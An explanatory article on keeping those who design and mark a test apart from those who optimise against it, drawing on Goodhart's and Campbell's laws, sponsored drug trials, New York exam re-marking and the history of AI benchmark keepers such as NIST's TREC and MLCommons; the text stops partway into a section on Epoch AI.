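# Separating those who design a measure from those who optimise against it: held-out tests, neutral benchmarks and third-party audits

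## What is kept apart from what, and why

Separating measurement from optimisation means that the people who design, safeguard and mark a test gain nothing from a high score. Examination boards work this way, and company auditors are supposed to. In artificial intelligence (AI), the practice covers tests whose questions the developers have never seen, benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing systems) run by a neutral body, and third-party audits. In these audits, an outside body with access to non-public information examines a developer's claims, systems and practices.

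If a school writes and marks its own leaving examination and the pass rate rises from 70 to 90 per cent in a year, the teaching may have improved. But the paper may also have been easier, the teachers may have concentrated on topics they knew would come up, the markers may have been lenient with pupils they liked, or the school may have kept its weakest pupils at home that day. A parent cannot tell from the figure which of these happened, and the head teacher may not be able to either. Having an outside board write the paper, keep it sealed and send the scripts to strangers for marking rules out most of the explanations other than better teaching, but the school can still keep weak pupils away because it decides who sits the exam.

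A *metric* is a rule that turns performance into a number, such as a pass rate or the share of coding problems solved. The *metric designer* decides what a test measures, writes its items and sets its scoring rules. The *metric optimiser* is whoever or whatever changes the thing being measured to raise its score. This can be a teacher, or a training algorithm that has no intentions but adjusts a model until the score improves. The *keeper* is the body that holds a benchmark, runs or supervises the test and publishes the results.

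The keeper's main instrument is the *held-out test set*, a set of items that the optimiser has not seen and cannot train on. Machine learning has relied on it for decades. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes the textbook version, in which a researcher draws training and test examples independently from the same source, fits the model on the training examples alone, and uses its score on the test examples to estimate how it will do on new data. Developers usually want some feedback while they work, so many keepers use a *public and private split*. Developers can check their progress against the public part, but only the private part counts for the final ranking. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of factual accuracy, publishes half of its test set. If a model does much better on the published half,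 it was probably trained on those items.

### The roles in a measurement

Between the decision to measure something and the printed result lie at least seven jobs, and one party may hold any number of them.

| Role | What it settles | What an interested party could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to measure | The ability or outcome that the number stands for | Pick something it already does well |
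| Writing items | The questions and their difficulty | Write easy ones, or ones close to its own practice material |
| Holding items | Who sees them, and when | Rehearse on them |
| Running the test | Time, tools and number of attempts; for an AI model, the *harness*, meaning the software, tools, prompts and limits within which it takes the test | Allow extra help or extra tries |
| Scoring | Which answers count as right | Mark generously, or drop awkward items |
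| Publishing | Which results outsiders see | Release only the good ones |
| Paying | Who does the work, and whether they get more of it | Hire a lenient tester and drop a severe one |

Hardly any real arrangement separates all seven. On Kaggle, a platform where thousands of teams may work on the same problem at once, an outside host typically supplies the problem. The platform can then hold the hidden test data and run the teams' code itself, on isolated machines with no network access, so the teams never have access to the test. This thoroughly separates holding and running the test from building the systems, but Kaggle belongs to Google, which builds AI models of its own. Sculley and colleagues write from Kaggle and disclose the ownership. Readers should probably discount their "gold standard" claim a little, though the mechanics they describe do not depend on it.

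Information about a test can also leak when the roles look separate. In a Kaggle competition on predicting earthquakes, competitors were not supposed to know anything about the test data, but a research paper had described it with summary statistics and a graph. A few teams found the paper and used it.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The standard explanations of why this separation is worthwhile date from the mid-1970s and come from monetary policy and the evaluation of social programmes.

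In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to try to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any statistical regularity of this sort "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The remark is easiest to find in Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, which deals with the British case. Britain had adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971. Needham (2011), in *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*, judges that the Bank of England's equations for the demand for money were "spectacularly wrong" in 1972.

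*Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned post on a central-banking blog written in Goodhart's voice, calls the law a humorous, throwaway line based on only limited observation. The years he observed also brought an oil shock, a jump in inflation and a property boom and bust, any of which could have upset a forecast. But Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure a country had picked as its target, which is suggestive but well short of proof. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording of 1997. It is a stronger claim than Goodhart's, which he qualified with "tend to".

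According to the same account, authorities who have set a target want to show that they met it, so they may ignore manipulation of the figure by the people they regulate. A designer who is not the optimiser can therefore still have a stake in the score. An education ministry that has promised better reading results, for example, is badly placed to run the reading test.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, reached a similar conclusion. He wrote in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more likely the indicator is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law concerns a number that stops being informative, and Campbell's adds that the schooling or policing it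 measures also gets worse.

Campbell's clearest example is an experiment in Texarkana. Private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on how much each child's achievement-test score rose. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. When an outside evaluator uncovered this, they argued that they had met the agreed goal of raising scores on that one test. Most people thought the practice scandalous. Campbell wanted institutions to deliberately build in outside watchdogs like this evaluator.

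Campbell did not think safeguards were enough to make a measure trustworthy. The vote count in Chicago had elaborate precautions, while the census had few, and those were easy to evade. Yet people trusted the census and distrusted the voting figures, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but the comparison is still a reason to doubt that procedure alone can make a high-stakes score trustworthy.

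### Overfitting and strategic conduct

Separation guards against two different failures, and they call for different splits.

*Overfitting* happens when a system comes to fit the particular items in a test instead of the ability those items sample. It can happen without intent or dishonesty, because developers routinely use test scores to choose between systems. Suppose a team writes a hundred programs that answer yes or no at random, tries them all on the same hundred questions and keeps the best. That program will score about 62 per cent on those questions but only about 50 per cent on fresh ones. When earlier test scores steer later submissions in this way, and the gains vanish on fresh items, this is called *adaptive overfitting*.

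*Contamination*, in which a model's training data includes test items or near copies of them, has a similar effect more directly. Developers train large models on text from across the internet, which contains many tests. By 2025, every major language model that Sculley and colleagues had tried showed detailed knowledge of standard test datasets from Kaggle. Surprisingly, they also report that although researchers had reused a famous image-recognition benchmark for years, the ranking of models hardly changed when others tested them on new images. That result is somewhat reassuring about adaptive overfitting in older systems, but it is little evidence about contamination in models whose training data outsiders cannot inspect.

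*Strategic conduct* begins when someone who understands the test wants a good score. It includes choosing an easy test, hiding failures and making false reports, and Campbell gives examples of each. When an employment office rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the easiest clients and neglected those who most needed help. He had also heard rumours of a first test in remedial education being given in a way that kept scores as low as possible, so that the later gain would look larger.

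Some police departments faced pressure over their "clearance rate", the share of crimes they solved. Officers responded by not recording complaints, or by recording them only after solving the case. Nobody else kept a record of complaints, so nobody could easily check. Campbell also cites Jerome Skolnick, who had studied the police at work and found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. These confessions improved the clearance rate, and Skolnick believed that many of them were false.

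In AI, the counterpart of the unrecorded complaint is *selective disclosure*, which means running many tests and publishing only the favourable results. It doesn't require bad intent. Campbell (1969) observed in *Reforms as experiments* that most administrators "wisely prefer" evaluations whose outcomes they can control, particularly when they expect the results to be published. Campbell meant "wisely" sincerely, because an official who has promised more than the budget can deliver is safer with an ambiguous result than with a clear failure.

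To prevent overfitting, it is enough to keep the test items from the people optimising against them and to limit how much score feedback they receive. This does not strictly require an outside body. A laboratory can withhold a test set from its own training team, and if the items do not leak, the score is sound as far as overfitting goes.

Sealing a test is not enough to prevent deliberate gaming, because a laboratory could run twenty sealed tests and announce only the best three. An outside party has to choose the test before the results are in, run it, score it and publish the results, whatever they are. That party should also not need the laboratory's goodwill to win its next contract. Sometimes separating fewer tasks can solve much of the problem. An independent log of complaints would have exposed the simplest police evasions, even with the police still doing everything else.

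The two failures are hard to tell apart in practice. After Texarkana, people kept arguing about whether a tutor may drill pupils on similar items from *other* tests, and a similar question arises when a developer trains a model on material that resembles a well-known benchmark. Outsiders can rarely establish intent, but for most purposes they do not need to, because a structure that keeps out cheats also assures honest researchers that they will not cheat by accident, as Sculley and colleagues point out.

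Another remedy is to lower the stakes without changing who does what. Campbell urged evaluators to refuse to judge individual administrators or clients and to evaluate only policies that others could adopt. His reasons were partly moral and, he admitted, partly cowardly, because people whose careers depend on an evaluation can sabotage it. His advice is hard to apply to a company whose sales depend on its position in a ranking.

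### What distance costs

People who stand apart from a system know less about it. Campbell describes a case in which the federal government planned to pay five anthropologists to observe the school system of an American city of 100,000 people for five years, in order to evaluate a reform there. They had no prior experience of any other American school system. They arrived after the reform had started, so they never saw what came before it, and they were not scheduled to study a comparable city without the reform. They were independent, but Campbell could not see how they would work out which of the things they observed were due to the reform, though he reserved judgement until he could read their reports.

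Distant designers may also measure the wrong thing. Soviet planners set production goals for factories by weight, number of items or monetary value. A nail factory made the largest nails it could when the goal was weight, and the smallest when the goal was number. When the goal was value, factories kept making a single product to avoid stopping to retool. All three figures had been useful summaries of output before they became goals. The planners did not run the factories, so designer and optimiser were already separate, but this did not prevent the problem, which a foreman could probably have predicted.

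Competition hosts make subtler mistakes of the same kind. In a Kaggle contest on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, the organisers planted artificial signals in real radio-telescope recordings and asked teams to detect them. According to Sculley and colleagues, the organisers took care to match the averages and spread of the planted signals to the background. But the code that made the signals used a lower numerical precision than the recordings, which left a tiny difference that was enough to tell them apart. A program could therefore score well by detecting this rounding difference. A held-out set would not expose the problem if the same code had generated its signals.

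Campbell's partial answer was to gather what insiders know without letting them decide the evaluation's conclusion. He wanted evaluators to collect the judgements of staff, clients and neighbours systematically, and to give everyone involved a formal way to add to the official story or correct it. Where those judgements contradicted the figures, he would treat the figures as suspect until someone understood why. For an AI benchmark, this suggests asking developers what the test ought to cover and letting them report broken items, but giving them no access to the final items and no part in running the test or publishing the results. Even this limited contact is a risk, because a developer who advises on coverage learns something about what will be in the test and has an incentive to recommend the things its own system already does well.

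## How results change when the measured party runs the measurement

Keeping testers separate from the party they measure has drawbacks, which have to be weighed against the error it prevents. Researchers in computational science, medicine and education have compared interested parties' results with those from other people, and in all three fields the interested parties' results were more favourable.

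That pattern does not prove bias. A drug company may pay only for trials it expects to succeed, in which case a neutral tester running the same trial would get the same result and separation would change nothing. Scientists may also get better results from their own method because they know how to set it up. A neutral tester would then get a different result even though nobody cheated. The most useful studies therefore compare two measurements of the same thing, one by someone with a stake in the result and one by someone without.

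### Authors who test their own methods

Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011) write in *The self-assessment trap* that computational biology journals often require researchers who publish a new method of analysis to compare it with existing ones. These researchers have to be "judge, jury and executioner", and their own method comes out best "in an unreasonable majority of cases".

In a 2011 post also called *The self-assessment trap*, a blogger at Simply Statistics recalled a series of talks about programs that align short stretches of DNA. Every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and a rival called Bowtie second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best, which is a reasonable inference because the speakers had a motive to favour their own programs but not Bowtie.

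For *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013) screened about 5,100 articles published in seven journals from 2010 to 2012 for studies of supervised classification, in which a program learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. They found 55 articles that compared at least two methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none reported that the new method did worse than existing ones. The other 12 only compared existing methods, and five of them named no clear winner.

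The count is less one-sided than it seems, because only about a third of the 43 papers claimed that the new method was more accurate in general. Another third claimed similar accuracy plus some other advantage, such as speed, and the rest claimed only that it performed about as well as competing methods. Boulesteix and colleagues used their own judgement to sort the papers, and chose the journals instead of sampling them.

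The survey also cannot show that any of the 43 comparisons was biased. Newer methods may be better, or unpublished failures could have produced the pattern. Boulesteix and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with an invented case in which ten teams have the same promising idea, which does not work. Eight get disappointing results and drop it. The ninth gets a good result by luck, and the tenth adjusts the method until it outperforms its competitors on the data at hand. Only the last two publish, so readers see two successes and no failures, even though nine of the ten teams measured honestly.

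Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, found a way to test whether newer methods are simply better. They studied methods for cleaning up raw data from a chip that measures DNA methylation, a chemical modification, at about 450,000 places in the genome. Researchers who introduce method B and compare it with an existing method A want B to win. If other researchers later introduce method C and compare it with both A and B, they want C to win but have no obvious stake in whether B beats A.

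Buchka and colleagues found 19 pairs of methods that had been compared both in the paper introducing the newer method and in later papers by other people. The newer method won 18 of the 19 comparisons (95 per cent) in the introducing papers. In the later papers, it won 64 per cent of 77 comparisons, with ties counting as half.

Both figures cover the same pairs of methods, so real progress cannot explain the drop, though it probably explains why the later figure is still above 50 per cent. Measured from a baseline of 50 per cent, about two-thirds of the new methods' apparent advantage disappeared when someone else ran the comparisons. This fraction is rough because the person who extracted the data knew which papers were which and expected this result, and because the count ignores the size of each win. The comparisons also overlap too much for standard margins of error to apply.

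Many of the papers contained several smaller comparisons, such as on different aspects of performance. When Buchka and colleagues counted these separately, the newer method won 83 per cent of them in the papers that introduced it and 61 per cent in later papers. Authors therefore do report losing some of the smaller comparisons, even when their method wins overall. Norel and colleagues had already found that when a paper uses more than two measures of performance, most methods fail to come first on all of them. Readers of a self-assessment can therefore learn something by asking for more measures than the authors headlined.

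The study by Buchka and colleagues cannot distinguish biased conduct from luck or skill. If authors publish only when their method happens to win, the method will look worse in later comparisons even if every measurement was honest. Skill could have the same effect, because the introducing paper compares a method run by its inventors with a rival run by people who know that rival less well, while in the later paper people relatively unfamiliar with both methods run them. Neither kind of paper shows what would happen if each inventor tuned their own method. But most users of the software did not invent it, so the later figure is probably the better guide for them.

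Boulesteix and colleagues describe how authors can favour their own method without meaning to. They tend to accept a poor result from a rival's program but look for a bug when their own gives one. They may also run a rival's method on unsuitable settings, or test their own on the same data they used to develop it. A held-out test set is meant to prevent the overfitting in that last case, but uneven debugging can happen even on data that nobody has seen before.

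### What makes a comparison neutral

Boulesteix and colleagues propose that someone other than the inventors should do the decisive comparison, and they set three conditions for a *neutral comparison study*:

- The comparison is the main point of the article, which does not set out to introduce a promising new method.
- The authors are reasonably neutral. Someone who published one of the methods six months earlier probably is not.
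- The authors choose the methods, data sets and measures of performance in a rational way, for example by sampling data sets from the field of interest.

The second condition is hard to meet. Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017), in *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, take it to mean that the authors have no favourite and, at least as a group, have about equal experience with every method. Few people know several competing methods equally well without having helped to develop one. One solution they mention is to bring together experts on rival methods, who may be neutral as a group even though none of them is individually. For example, experts on two competing curve-fitting techniques wrote a joint comparison, so each technique had someone on the team who knew how to use it.

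This also bears on the blogger's conclusion about Bowtie. Boulesteix and colleagues considered extracting neutral results from ordinary papers by ignoring the new method and comparing only its rivals. They advised caution, because authors put most of their effort into their own method and may run all the others badly. Buchka and colleagues relied on this kind of comparison for many of their later results, which is another reason to treat the 64 per cent as approximate.

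A neutral study can still be a poor one. The comparison studies in the 2013 survey used a median of only five data sets. The ranking of methods varies greatly between data sets, so two neutral teams could easily reach opposite conclusions. A reader would want several such studies, preferably with different data, before treating a ranking as settled.

### Drug trials that manufacturers pay for

Medicine has a much larger literature on the subject. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed it in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They examined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. They concluded that sponsorship by manufacturers leads to more favourable results and conclusions than sponsorship from other sources. According to Global Family Doctor, 19 of the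 papers reported on the size of the treatment effect, but in such different ways that the reviewers could not combine them.

Lisa Bero, the senior author, told Medical Xpress in 2017 that the review gave "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases results. The association between industry funding and favourable results is well supported, but comparing sponsored with unsponsored studies does not establish that the funding causes the difference. Because trials are expensive, a sensible company will fund trials of drugs that did well in earlier research. Sponsored trials would then succeed more often even if none of them were biased.

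Lundh and colleagues also report that standard assessments of a study's risk of bias do not account for the difference. The cause could still be something those assessments miss, such as an unfair choice of dose for the rival drug, or companies could be choosing to test drugs that are likely to do well.

They also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with the studies' own results less often than those of other studies did, with a ratio of 0.83. The choice of drug is less able to explain this finding, because a company that had backed a better drug would get good results and could honestly draw good conclusions from them. This suggests that the difference arises when people write up the results. The evidence is modest, since it comes from six papers and the 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.70 to 0.98, barely excludes no difference.

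A stronger test comes from trials in which two companies each compared the same two drugs. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) collected such trials of second-generation antipsychotics, the newer drugs for schizophrenia, in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. They replaced the drug names in 30 abstracts of industry-sponsored trials with "Drug A" and "Drug B", removed the doses, and gave the abstracts to two physicians who did not know who had paid for each trial. The physicians agreed every time on which drug the abstract favoured, and in 27 of the 30 it was the sponsor's.

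Heres and colleagues grouped trials by drug pair and sponsor, and found that trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who had paid. If olanzapine is better than risperidone, that could explain why trials funded by its maker favour it, but not why trials funded by risperidone's maker favour risperidone. Sponsors having better drugs therefore cannot explain the whole pattern.

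A company can still choose to measure an outcome on which its drug will do better. Heres and colleagues give the example of a trial comparing weight gain when the sponsor's drug is already known to cause little and its rival a lot. The result would be true, and an independent laboratory hired to run the trial as specified would reproduce it, because the fault is in the choice of what to measure.

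Dosing is a more direct problem. By the mid-1990s several studies had put the best dose of risperidone at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, with more side effects and no extra benefit above that. Some competitors' trials allowed up to 12 milligrams, while risperidone's own maker used 2 to 6 in some of its trials. Other trials limited olanzapine to 15 milligrams a day, although 20 was the most effective dose. Such design choices could make a rival drug look worse, and randomly allocating patients would not correct them. Heres and colleagues stress that they could not prove these choices changed any result. Proving it would require repeating a trial without the suspect feature.

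Comparisons from other sources suggest that the drugs have a consistent order, rather than each beating another in a circle. Patient Care Online describes CATIE, a large American trial of antipsychotics, as funded by the National Institutes of Health, a government body. According to MDedge's *Which antipsychotic do I choose next?*, 64 per cent of CATIE patients on olanzapine had stopped taking it after 18 months, against 74 per cent on risperidone and 82 per cent on quetiapine. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, which pooled symptom scores from 78 studies, ranked the three drugs in the same order. Many of those studies were probably sponsored. If so, their scores may have been more trustworthy than their abstracts. The ranking is open to dispute, since one commentator on CATIE saw "no winners or losers" in it.

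Sponsored trials are still worth running. Heres and colleagues found that they often had better methods than independent ones, with careful randomisation, regular audits and staff who knew the drug well. The nine trials without company funding had between 9 and 113 patients per group, and the smallest had little power to detect a difference. Swapping a biased trial for one that small would replace bias with random error. Heres and colleagues suggest a simpler fix for dosing. The sponsor could ask the rival manufacturer to recommend the dose of its own drug, or use outside experts and name them in the report. The person setting up each competitor would then want it to do well, as in the joint paper on curve-fitting.

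### Exams marked in the pupil's own school

The best causal evidence comes from New York, where the authorities changed who marked an exam while the exam itself stayed much the same. During the 2000s, high-school pupils in the state needed certain marks on the Regents exams in five core subjects to graduate. The pass marks were 55 and 65 out of 100, and 65 gradually became the requirement. Teachers at the pupil's own school marked the papers. State rules also required them to re-mark any mathematics or science paper that scored from 60 to 64, but not those that had just passed.

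Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, looked for tampering by counting how many pupils got each mark. With hundreds of thousands of pupils, these counts should change gradually, so about as many should get 64 as 65, the pass mark. Pupils could not aim for exactly 65, because only the markers had the chart that converted raw points into final marks. If there are too few papers just below the pass mark and too many on it, a pattern economists call *bunching*, the markers are the likely reason.

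To measure it, Dee and colleagues counted the papers at each mark, set aside the marks around the threshold, and fitted a smooth curve to the rest. The curve estimates how many papers would have received each mark if nobody had interfered. They then worked out how many papers were missing below the threshold and how many extra there were at or just above it, and averaged the two figures. If F(s) is the actual share of papers at mark s and C(s) is the share the curve predicts, the estimate is:

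½ × [sum of C(s) − F(s) just below the pass mark + sum of F(s) − C(s) at or just above it]

Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 papers at each mark from 60 to 64, but there are only 600 at each, and 2,000 more than expected at 65. Markers have then probably lifted 2,000 of the 5,000 papers that should have narrowly failed, or 40 per cent. Dee and colleagues studied about 1.6 million actual papers from 2004 to 2010 and estimate that markers lifted 44 per cent of those close to a pass mark, or about 6 per cent of all papers.

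The re-marking does not look like the correction of honest mistakes. Honest corrections would have lowered some marks as well as raised others, but there was no surplus of papers just below the range that schools re-marked. On the English exam, one extra point on an essay usually added four marks, so a marker could lift a paper from 61 or 64 to a pass with a single change, but a paper on 60 needed two. The gap in the English marks is consistent with markers making the single change and mostly leaving the papers on 60 alone. New York's tests for younger pupils also had important thresholds, but the state marked those tests centrally, and their marks showed no bunching.

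In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of the suspicious marks. That May the state banned re-marking, and in October it ruled that from January 2013 teachers could no longer mark their own students' exams. In June 2012 New York City piloted central marking for 164 high schools, with teachers at the central sites marking papers from other schools. The table gives the estimated share of papers near the 65 threshold that markers lifted over it.

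| June exams | Who marked | Pilot schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school, with re-marking | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | Own school, no re-marking | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | Central sites for pilot schools, own school for the others | 0.4%, statistically no different from zero | 12.3% |
| 2013 | Central sites for all | None detected | None detected |

The 2012 row is the most informative because both groups took their exams under the same ban and after the same bad publicity, but the tampering disappeared only where outsiders did the marking. Neither of the innocent explanations works here. A pupil's finished script does not improve when a familiar teacher reads it, and selecting stronger pupils could not explain the difference, since the method compares the marks with what the same group of pupils should have received.

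Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat assigned auditors to factories at random, but schools in the city's pilot mostly joined through existing networks or along with others in the same building. Even so, Dee and colleagues found no significant difference in earlier exam performance between pilot schools and other schools, and city officials told them that nobody had targeted particular schools.

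Most of the improvement came before the markers changed. The share of lifted papers fell by about four-fifths between 2010 and 2011, when schools still marked their own exams but could no longer re-mark them. Some of that fall may be due to the newspaper stories. Dee and colleagues also point out that no school tried central marking without the ban, so nobody knows whether it would have worked alone. Still, an organiser who cannot afford outside markers could get a good deal of the benefit by not letting insiders revisit disappointing results.

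Contrary to what Campbell's law would suggest, the motive for tampering was not pressure on schools to improve their results. Tampering was already common in 2001 and 2002, before federal and city rules tied a school's standing to its exam results, and was no more common afterwards. Schools under pressure to improve tampered about as much as schools in good standing. In an experiment that paid staff bonuses partly for exam results, schools that could earn the bonus raised the marks on a slightly smaller share of papers than schools that could not, 41 per cent against 44.

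Dee and colleagues think many teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. Near the threshold, markers were less likely to help pupils with many absences or a record of bad behaviour, so they seem to have used what they knew about each pupil. A rule against paying markers by results would not have stopped this, because the markers knew the pupils, or at least had reason to care what happened to them.

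Their kindness had mixed effects. Dee and colleagues estimate that lifting a paper over the threshold raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. It also lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points, probably because some pupils moved on without having learned the basics. After the reforms, most pupils who narrowly failed retook the exam, and some did much better the second time.

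Bunching only reveals tampering that clusters around a threshold. If a school added three marks to every paper, the whole curve would shift but stay smooth. To detect that, someone would need to compare the school's results with a separate test that it had no reason to inflate, such as a national one.

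## Who keeps AI benchmarks, and how each arrangement has held up

New York could take exam marking away from schools because the state already ran the exams, but nobody has that authority over AI. Government agencies, groups of competing companies, non-profits, data suppliers and the developers themselves all keep benchmarks. They differ in who pays them and how much they stand to gain from a particular result.

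### Government bodies: speech recognition and TREC

The oldest arrangement grew out of a funding crisis, which followed an AI boom that began in the late 1970s. During the boom, researchers working on language promised more in each grant proposal than in the last, and declared the old problems solved when the money ran out. Church and Hestness (2019) call this a pyramid system in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*. When Church was about to write an early paper on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, people told him the field had already solved this problem and everything else in syntax.

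In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne restarted funding for speech recognition research at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military. He required every group to work on the same task with the same data and to take regular tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that does not sell speech recognisers. In the summer of 1986, government staff drafting the first speech tests discussed the procedure with researchers at Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Texas Instruments and other laboratories, so the people being tested had some say in its design.

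At first, some of the military's prospective buyers thought that no amount of measurement would make the technology work, and researchers complained that being measured was like being back in first grade. The linguist Mark Liberman, whose account Church and Hestness follow, says measurement succeeded partly because it made the programme "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Sponsors could see progress from year to year without relying on the researchers' own descriptions. Groups without DARPA funding also began to take part.

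Researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, and so optimising against a metric. People later automated this kind of optimisation in machine translation, where the usual metric, BLEU, compares a program's output with human translations. Church and Hestness expected the automatic search to find bad translations that scored well. In their judgement it worked remarkably well, so heavy optimisation does not always ruin a measure.

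NIST applied the same method to search engines in the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which began in 1991. Harman, in *Overview of the Fourth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-4)*, names DARPA and NIST as joint sponsors of the 1995 round and lists faster transfer of technology among its goals. NIST's *TREC Lingo* describes the yearly cycle:

1. In spring, the organisers give registered teams a collection of documents, some practice queries and instructions.
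2. The teams build their systems.
3. Two or three weeks before the deadline, the organisers release the real queries. Each team runs its own system and sends in a ranked list of documents for every query.
4. The organisers pool the top documents from all the lists. Assessors, usually contractors hired by NIST, judge which ones are relevant.
5. The organisers score each list, and the teams compare methods at a conference in November. The data later become available to other researchers.

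Nobody can leak the answer key before the deadline, because the assessors have not written it yet. The weak point is the third step, when teams have the queries on their own machines for a couple of weeks and a dishonest one could adjust its system to them by hand. Pooling also creates a problem for later users of the data, because researchers commonly count unjudged documents as irrelevant. A new system then gets no credit for finding good documents that all the original teams missed. NIST says that its judgements cover far more documents than those in many other collections, which reduces the problem.

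TREC also keeps the stakes low, much as Campbell advised. Under NIST's *Agreement Concerning Dissemination of TREC Results*, participants may not use their results in advertisements or in press releases to national media, or compare themselves with other named teams on individual tests. Marketing leaflets and websites may mention results if they report them accurately and cite the full proceedings. NIST can bar violators from future rounds.

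NIST's *TREC Statement on Product Testing and Advertising* (2012) gives another reason for these rules. A company may enter a research prototype instead of the product it sells, or deliberately weaken one part of a system to study another. The scores are comparable as experiments but would mislead a customer. AI developers now put benchmark scores in their launch announcements, so a benchmark keeper who copied TREC's procedure without its advertising rules would face much more pressure than TREC did.

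Government money made this possible. NIST estimates a return of at least $3.35 for every dollar that it and its partners invested in TREC. NIST is not a neutral judge of its own programme, but IBM has also credited TREC with helping to improve its products.

The main failing of these evaluations was that, even without cheating, systems did much better in the official tests than on the tasks that sponsors in government and industry cared about. Jack Godfrey, who worked on speech data, noticed this difference. Church and Hestness call it "Godfrey's gap" and blame it largely on drawing test and training data from the same source. The test items were unseen, but they resembled the training data more closely than real users' speech or writing would. Funding agencies responded by setting harder conditions, such as surprise languages and tasks with very little training data.

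A newer dispute is over whether language models can replace human relevance assessors. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared NIST's manual assessment at TREC 2024 with three cheaper processes that used a language model to different degrees. They concluded that fully automatic judgements could replace manual ones for measuring how well each submission did overall. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) replied that this claim "does not withstand scrutiny", and pointed out that other researchers had drawn the opposite conclusion from similar evidence nearly two years earlier.

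Even if Upadhyay and colleagues are right about the 2024 data, automatic assessors would weaken the separation. A team can probably run the same language model on its drafts as often as it likes and keep whatever scores best, whereas it cannot hire NIST's contractors to mark them. An automatic judge that agrees with people at first may disagree with them badly once teams optimise against it. According to NIST's *Call for Participation*, TREC's 2026 programme includes a new track, AutoJudge, that collects automatic judgements before the official human ones are available, then ranks the judges by how well they agree with the human assessments.

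### Consortia of competitors: SPEC and MLCommons

Sellers can also agree on a test among themselves. In the late 1980s, computer buyers had many makes to choose from but few comparable performance figures. Each vendor published numbers for some applications and left out others. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), founded in 1988, got vendors to run an agreed set of programs covering many kinds of work.

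SPEC's scoring rule makes it less profitable to tune a machine for one program. For each program, the vendor divides the time that a baseline machine takes by the time that the new machine takes, which gives a speed-up r. The score for n programs is the geometric mean of the speed-ups:

(r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

If a vendor makes one program out of ten run eight times as fast as on the baseline machine, and the other nine run at the baseline speed, the ordinary average of the speed-ups is 1.7, but the geometric mean is only about 1.23, so vendors do better by improving the whole range of programs. Buyers who care about one kind of work can still look up its result.

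MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computer systems train and run AI models, drew on this tradition. Vendors' staff helped write it. Hestness, who took part in the preparations, worked for the chip company Cerebras when he and Church published their survey. Some members of MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs MLPerf, make or rent out the hardware being tested.

MLCommons relies on competing vendors to check each other's results. Vendors run the tests on their own equipment and hand over their code and records, which the other entrants can inspect and challenge before MLCommons publishes the results. Competitors know where to look for tricks and have a commercial reason to find them. This resembles the suggestion that when a drug company tests its drug against a competitor's, the competitor should choose the dose of its own drug.

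However, rivals have no reason to object to a task that flatters all the current entrants, and the buyers who would object are not among the reviewers. Church and Hestness expected MLPerf to adopt SPEC's single score, but it publishes separate results for separate tasks. Vendors choose which tasks to enter, so peer review can catch false numbers only in the results they submit.

MLCommons hides the official prompts for AILuminate, its test of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests, and offers developers a separate practice set. Developers who knew the exact wording could train a model to refuse those prompts and little else. A speed test can use public tasks because a machine still has to do the work.

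Keeping the prompts secret gives up some of the benefit of peer review, since rivals cannot check them and outsiders have to trust the consortium's staff. The prompts are also not fully secret if a developer's own servers receive them during the test. Sculley and colleagues recommend treating a test as leaked once anyone sends it "over the wire" to a model.

### A non-profit paid by a developer: Epoch AI and FrontierMath

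Good test items are expensive, and preparing them brings researchers little prestige. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) complain in *Benchmarking is Broken* that work on datasets has lower status in machine learning than work on models. A non-profit that wants hundreds of original problems from experts may find that the only willing funder is an AI company.

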